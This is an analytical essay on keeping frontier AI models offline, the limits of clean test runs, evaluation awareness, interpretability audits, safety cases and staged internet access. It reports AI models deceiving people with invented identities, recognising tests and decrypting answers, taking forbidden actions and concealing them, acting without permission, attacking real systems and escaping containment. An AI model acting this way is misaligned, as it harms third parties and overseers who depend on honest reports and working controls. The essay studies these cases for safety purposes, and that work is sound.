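OpenAI already had doubts about air gaps in 2024, when it was mainly worried about thieves rather than its own models. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls "airgap" an "underspecified term" that underplays the compromises needed for systems designed to be connected. Some valuable files, such as the keys to a store of cryptocurrency, can stay offline permanently, but a model's weights can't, because customers need to send requests to the machines that hold them and researchers need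 to train them further. OpenAI preferred to separate sensitive work from the internet and other untrusted networks while keeping a carefully designed connection for managing the machines.

Its current arrangement is similar. According to Clubic, researchers still run experiments remotely, while the models can reach only the offline world. This avoids most of the drawbacks Adler described, but the researchers' connection still needs its own protection.

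The delays are easier to measure. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer and its 11-day pause in September add up to 25 days. Some of its work lost less time because the summer measures did not stop all research, training or customer-facing products, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*.

Repairing isolation after it had failed required these pauses. Maintaining it also takes resources. OpenAI now requires a simulated attack on its barriers before each frontier training run, and it spends computing power on monitoring. Nobody outside the company knows how the cost of these measures compares with the cost of training.

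### What a user without the web would lose

The fairest way to measure how much an internet connection helps users is to compare the same model with and without it. Google did something close to this for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the model scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with web search and the ability to run code, or about 22% more correct answers. The web may account for only part of the gain, because Google added both tools at once.

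The difference can be much larger or smaller on other tests. OpenAI's BrowseComp, published in 2025, tests whether models can locate facts that are hard to find online. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of its questions without browsing and 1.9% with it. Deep Research, a system that OpenAI had trained to browse, answered 51.5%. Web access was little help on this test to a model that had not learned to search well. If models trained on stored pages don't learn to browse well, customers will have worse agents even after the company connects them to the web.

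These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may depend on the web more or less than they did. The tests also measure only how well a model finds and works out answers. A stored copy of the web could preserve much of that ability for subjects that change slowly, but a disconnected model could not look up this morning's share price, book a flight or send an email.

### One developer acting alone

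Companies increasingly sell agents that do tasks like these, so they have to end or considerably loosen the isolation used in training when the product goes on sale. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that nearly all the benefit of model weights to society comes from using them online. A company that kept its models offline would have to sell something else or lose customers to companies that connected theirs.

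Open models make the problem worse, because their developers publish the weights. Whoever downloads them decides whether to connect the model to the internet, and the original developer can't withdraw it. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If a developer kept a new closed model offline for six months after training, then on average people could be running an open model of similar ability, with full internet access, for the last two. The 25 days of pauses at OpenAI would use up about a fifth of a four-month lead, if they delayed all its work equally.

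There is a lot of variation around the average. According to the newsletter *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, Kimi K3 ranked third among all models on a widely used index when it appeared, although its developer had yet to publish the weights. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, so holding them in memory would require at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Published weights can be run anywhere in the world, but only a company, a university or a fairly wealthy individual could run the largest models on their own machines.

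Adler's objection was also specifically about a company acting alone. If all the leading developers accepted the same restrictions, none would fall behind the others, although users would still wait longer for new models. The agreement would have to include developers of open models, or they would close the gap that lets the leading developers wait.

### What partial isolation can still do

Supporters of isolation can accept all of this and reply that an imperfect barrier still limits accidents and gains time. According to IANS, OpenAI justifies its rule by saying that live access gives a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect systems beyond the company's control. Most of the known incidents in 2026 involved agents that went too far while trying to complete a task. An agent can't submit a real form by mistake or attack the wrong company's website if it has no connection to them.

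Isolation also greatly reduces the number of people a model can deceive. According to the Harvard Gazette, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that agents in its tests had invented online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies. An isolated agent could try this only on the staff who work with it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive AI still needs access to the platforms where people communicate.

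A barrier also slows an agent that is trying to escape, which helps if someone is watching and can stop it quickly. Developers can use the months before release to examine a model and fix the faults they find.

The reply doesn't cover cases where the model misleads an operator, or where someone takes a harmful program out of isolation believing it is safe. It also doesn't cover a stolen copy, another developer's model, or anything the system does after release. Isolation helps with these harms only if developers learn enough during the delay to prevent them, and a developer acting alone may have only a few months before a comparable open model is available.

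## How to tell that behaviour is known well enough to connect a system

Before developers connect a system to the internet, they have to decide what counts as knowing how it behaves. It could mean that they have tested it and seen no failure, that they have worked out an upper limit on how often it fails, or that they can explain why it will not fail, even in situations nobody has tried. The joint argument needs something close to such an explanation, but most of the evidence developers have comes from tests.

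### How much clean tests prove

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every run, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To set an upper limit, testers find the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the system fails less than 3 times in 10,000, because a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure in those runs. If customers use the system a million times a day, this still allows up to 300 failures a day. The real number could be zero, but testers can't tell from these runs. Lowering this limit to one failure a day would take 3 million runs without a failure. A single failure in the original 10,000 runs would raise the limit to about 470 a day.

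The limit also doesn't account for how harmful a failure is, so an invented police tip that lands in a spam folder counts the same as an attack on a hospital. For a failure so harmful that a developer would accept it only once in a billion uses, they would need 3 billion clean runs. That would take about 57 years with 1,000 copies of the system running at once and ten minutes per run.

The upper limit also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, it doubles to 6/n. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access. Staff came across them in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. Claude then reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged in a wider search, and found no more incidents.

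### When runs are not independent

Developers can produce 10,000 runs by repeating each of 100 tasks 100 times. If the model's failures depend mainly on the task, this is closer to 100 independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3%, or up to 30,000 failures a day at a million daily uses.

Runs can also affect each other. In the July attack, agents working on separate tasks exchanged messages, so one agent's discovery could lead many others to fail in the same way. Nobody could have estimated the risk by testing the agents one at a time.

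If developers fix a fault and rerun the tests that revealed it, passing them shows mainly that the repair works on those cases. Developers need new tests to find out whether the fault remains in a slightly different form.

### When tests do not resemble use

The 3/n limit applies only to situations like those in the tests. A model could browse a stored copy of the web perfectly and still behave badly on the live web when a stranger replies or a page contains instructions written to mislead it.

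If a share q of real use is unlike anything in the tests, the most that developers can say is that

failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

because the system might fail every time in the untested situations. With 10,000 clean runs and q at 1%, the limit is about 1.03%, or roughly 10,300 failures a day at a million uses. Further offline runs reduce only the first term, so even an unlimited number would leave 10,000.

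OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group of employees used a model that could work on a task for a very long time, and saw kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not caught. Those tests may still have been good at measuring what they covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and started monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

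### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task. In one of them, o3, covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less common, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

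The problem has continued in newer models. When Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic in early 2026, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. Blockchain News, summarising a March 2026 post by Anthropic, reported that the same model realised it was being tested during a web browsing evaluation, then found the answers online and decrypted them. Keeping the test offline would have protected the answers but would not have stopped the model from recognising the test.

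Clean runs are less informative if a model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 80% of them and always behaves well in those. Only 2,000 of 10,000 clean runs then provide evidence about how it behaves when it treats its actions as real, and the upper limit on failures rises from 300 a day to 1,500. Even this limit is optimistic, because the tests the model fails to recognise may be unusually simple.

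A model can also mistake real use for a test. In Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Claude models attacked real systems after the testers had told them they were in a simulation. So developers need to know how a model behaves in tests and in real use, both when it correctly identifies which one it is in and when it doesn't. Offline testing can cover only its behaviour in tests.

Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from records of real work that earlier models did, since these look less artificial. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI, in its September 2026 guidelines, asks developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds above which work stops. A low rate would be only mildly reassuring, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

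### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers can sometimes estimate the probability of a failure before it happens. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful answer even if it never does so in testing.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers forecast rare behaviour from small samples. They estimated the probability of a harmful behaviour for each prompt in a test set, and found that the highest probabilities grew in a fairly regular pattern as they added prompts. If that pattern holds, they can use it to predict the highest probabilities among far more prompts than they have tested.

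In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has p = e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Testers who ran each prompt once would almost certainly see nothing. Suppose the trend in the sample is that the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Prompts | Highest p | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | e⁻¹⁰ | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | e⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | e⁻²·⁵ | 8% |
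| 1,000,000 | e⁻¹·²⁵ | 29% |

With a million different prompts, at least one would produce the harmful answer more than a quarter of the time. The trend would have given warning of this, but a test of 1,000 prompts that produced no harmful answers would not have.

The Anthropic team found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as it had sampled, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. This is better than counting failures, but the forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the sample. They would miss a hidden trigger like Filan's, because it has no effect on ordinary prompts and so the sample would show no trend to extend. The method also suits a single answer better than an agent's work over several days, in which harm may depend on how a website responds.

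In 2024, researchers at the Alignment Research Center used small transformers to compare two other ways of estimating the probability of a rare output. One searched for inputs that made the output more likely, then corrected the estimate for having chosen those inputs deliberately. The other extrapolated from the model's activations. Both did better than simple sampling, and the search did best.

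### What inspection adds

Inspection could help with situations that no test covers, because a fault may be visible inside the network before anything triggers it. Olah's "mulligan" is a modest version of this idea, in which developers find a bad model before release and train another. He also wanted them to audit models throughout training, so that they could catch faults before the end.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an "auditing game" that Olah's team at OpenAI used to try to measure whether its interpretability tools were good enough. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to identify the change using only the tools, without seeing the network's mistakes. This tests the tools much better than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, because the first researcher knows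 the right answer.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar exercise with a language model. One team trained a fault into the model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. Amodei wanted to develop these tools into a "brain scan" with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including deception, and thought such scans would probably become a key part of testing the most capable models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

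Amodei was less confident about how long the full "MRI" would take, betting that it would arrive within five to ten years. He said Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

Detecting most problems would not by itself be enough to justify connecting a system. Suppose inspection catches 80% of models with a dangerous fault, and the training method keeps producing the same fault. If developers discard each model that fails and train another, the chance that a faulty one has passed by the fifth attempt is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. They need to fix the cause of the fault in training instead of just retraining until a model passes. But if they train directly against the inspection tool, the model may learn to look harmless to it, a danger that Olah and his co-authors also recognised.

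Inspecting models' internals has already influenced how developers judge them. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented being in a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This gave the company a reason to trust the model's good test results somewhat less. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described rare cases in which early versions took forbidden actions and tried to hide them. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. Anthropic took this as evidence that the models had represented their actions as deceptive, which was not always clear from what they wrote.

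In the Mythos case, researchers already had suspicious behaviour to investigate, and the internal evidence helped them interpret it. Finding an unknown fault in a model that has behaved well is harder, and may become harder still as models improve. Olah expected them to become easier to interpret up to about human level, then to start using concepts that people find alien.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a fault that nobody can feasibly detect, even with full access to the weights. The result concerns deliberately planted faults, so it doesn't imply that ordinary training produces undetectable ones. But if a seller might be malicious, a buyer can't rely on inspection alone and would also need evidence about how the seller trained the model.

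### The conditions developers have published

OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until improvements "justify broader internet access". Its reasons for the present rule, as quoted by Engadget, are the state of alignment research, its monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. Whether the condition is met therefore depends partly on people outside OpenAI. If website owners fixed more security flaws in their sites, OpenAI could have a stronger case for connecting the same model.

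Anthropic's condition is that it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. This is narrower and easier to test, but the company has not published a target, such as the share of violations its monitors may miss. By the 3/n rule, Anthropic could be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of violations if the monitor caught all of about 300 new ones. Real incidents are much rarer than that, so most of the 300 would have to be artificial, and those might be easier to detect. OpenAI's evidence for its own monitors is similarly thin, because its replay of the July attack tested them on a single incident that it had already studied.

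OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a 2025 policy that ties safeguards to a model's abilities, requires the company to halt development if a model reaches the "critical" level, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. One critic called this circular, because OpenAI sets the standard and had not published it. Even if staff followed the process perfectly, outsiders would not know what staff had checked.

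In late 2026 OpenAI also proposed that developers adopt shared thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. A company would lose less by waiting if other developers followed the same rule. But the proposal did not specify where the threshold would be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

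None of these conditions requires an architecture that people understand. OpenAI's activation detectors use a model's internals, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire will analyse its models during training. Apollo, METR and another evaluator, Transluce, will look for covert behaviour and for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and tests. All four will study models that OpenAI has built in the usual way. Amodei argued in 2025 that governments should not yet require companies to scan their models, because the methods were too undeveloped for anyone to know what a law should require. A company that wanted to impose such a requirement on itself would face the same difficulty.

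### Safety cases

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment, and Anthropic has adopted this definition. Operators of dangerous equipment have used safety cases for decades, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers also use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

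A safety case requires the developer to give a positive reason to proceed. Testers usually look for a reason not to release a model, and the release goes ahead if they don't find one. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that the ideal conclusion would be an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. In 2024 it sketched three possible arguments, one of which relied on interpretability, but it did not present any of them as a full safety case, which could run to hundreds of pages.

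After the September 20 escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

The guidelines ask developers to cover how they train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. On the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out how staff would then review the argument:

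1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the case. Any one of them can stop the run.
4. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, staff pause all the affected runs.

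The dissent report is a good idea, since people who have spent months on a model are badly placed to find flaws in their own argument. The individual vetoes help too, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI, which loses money and time whenever it pauses. The company's plans to let auditors check the evidence and to count safety in senior staff's performance reviews might partly offset this pressure. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

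Safety engineers have started to examine how AI companies use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, emphasise that a safety case applies to a given context. Developers might justify continuing to train a model offline by arguing that, even if it had harmful aims, the barriers would hold and staff would stop the model in time. That argument doesn't justify connecting the model, because connecting it removes those barriers. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model by employees or customers. OpenAI would need a separate case for each of those uses, with more evidence about the model itself.

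### Connecting in stages

Developers can move a system from offline to online in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into research, use by employees, and use by customers, with a safety review before each move. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure of the model's alignment. It relies more on alignment as the model gains access.

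*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that models at the employee stage can use the wider internet, Slack and OpenAI's code. So although OpenAI has set no date for reconnecting its training runs, it connects finished models once they pass the first review. That review matters more for the outside world than the rule about training, but OpenAI has not published a pass mark for it.

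The reviews can stop a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more often acted without permission. OpenAI based this decision on the model's behaviour and, as far as outsiders know, did not need to understand its components.

A developer could also divide the stages more finely. A cautious plan might look like this:

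| Access | What developers would have to show first |
|---|---|
| Stored pages and simulated services | The barriers hold against the strongest models available, and staff can stop a run quickly |
| Live pages, for reading only | The filter blocks forms, logins and uploads even when a model tries to use them |
| Actions on a few sites whose owners have agreed, with a person approving each one | The model stops when told to, and reviewers catch harmful actions that colleagues have planted among the requests |
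| Ordinary work by employees | Monitors catch nearly all violations in new tests, and behaviour on live sites matches behaviour offline |
| A limited group of customers | The failure rate in real work is low enough for the number of expected uses |
| General release | The same, at a much larger scale and with people deliberately trying to misuse the system |

This deals with some of the weaknesses of offline testing, because each stage provides evidence from real use. The arithmetic also shows how large the steps can be. If a stage has n uses and no failures, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, so they should allow for up to

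3 × m/n

failures in the next m uses. Going from 10,000 uses to 100,000 could therefore bring up to 30 failures. Going straight to 10 million could bring up to 3,000. Small steps keep the number down, and developers should take the next one only if they could tolerate that many failures of the kinds they have not yet ruled out.

They also have to be able to reverse a step. OpenAI has built a Control Room that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of the instruction, without relying on each project to have its own shutdown mechanism. This should make the final part of the response far quicker than it was in the September escape, but someone still has to decide to use it. A step can't be reversed once customers have downloaded the model's weights, so the plan works only for models that stay on the developer's machines.

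Expanding a model's access in careful stages can still fail if the model behaves well until it reaches a certain level of access, or if its first failure is a catastrophe, because real use at the earlier stages would give no warning. To rule out such a failure, developers would need to understand the model well enough to explain why it can't happen. So far, researchers have proved such facts only about small networks or single layers.
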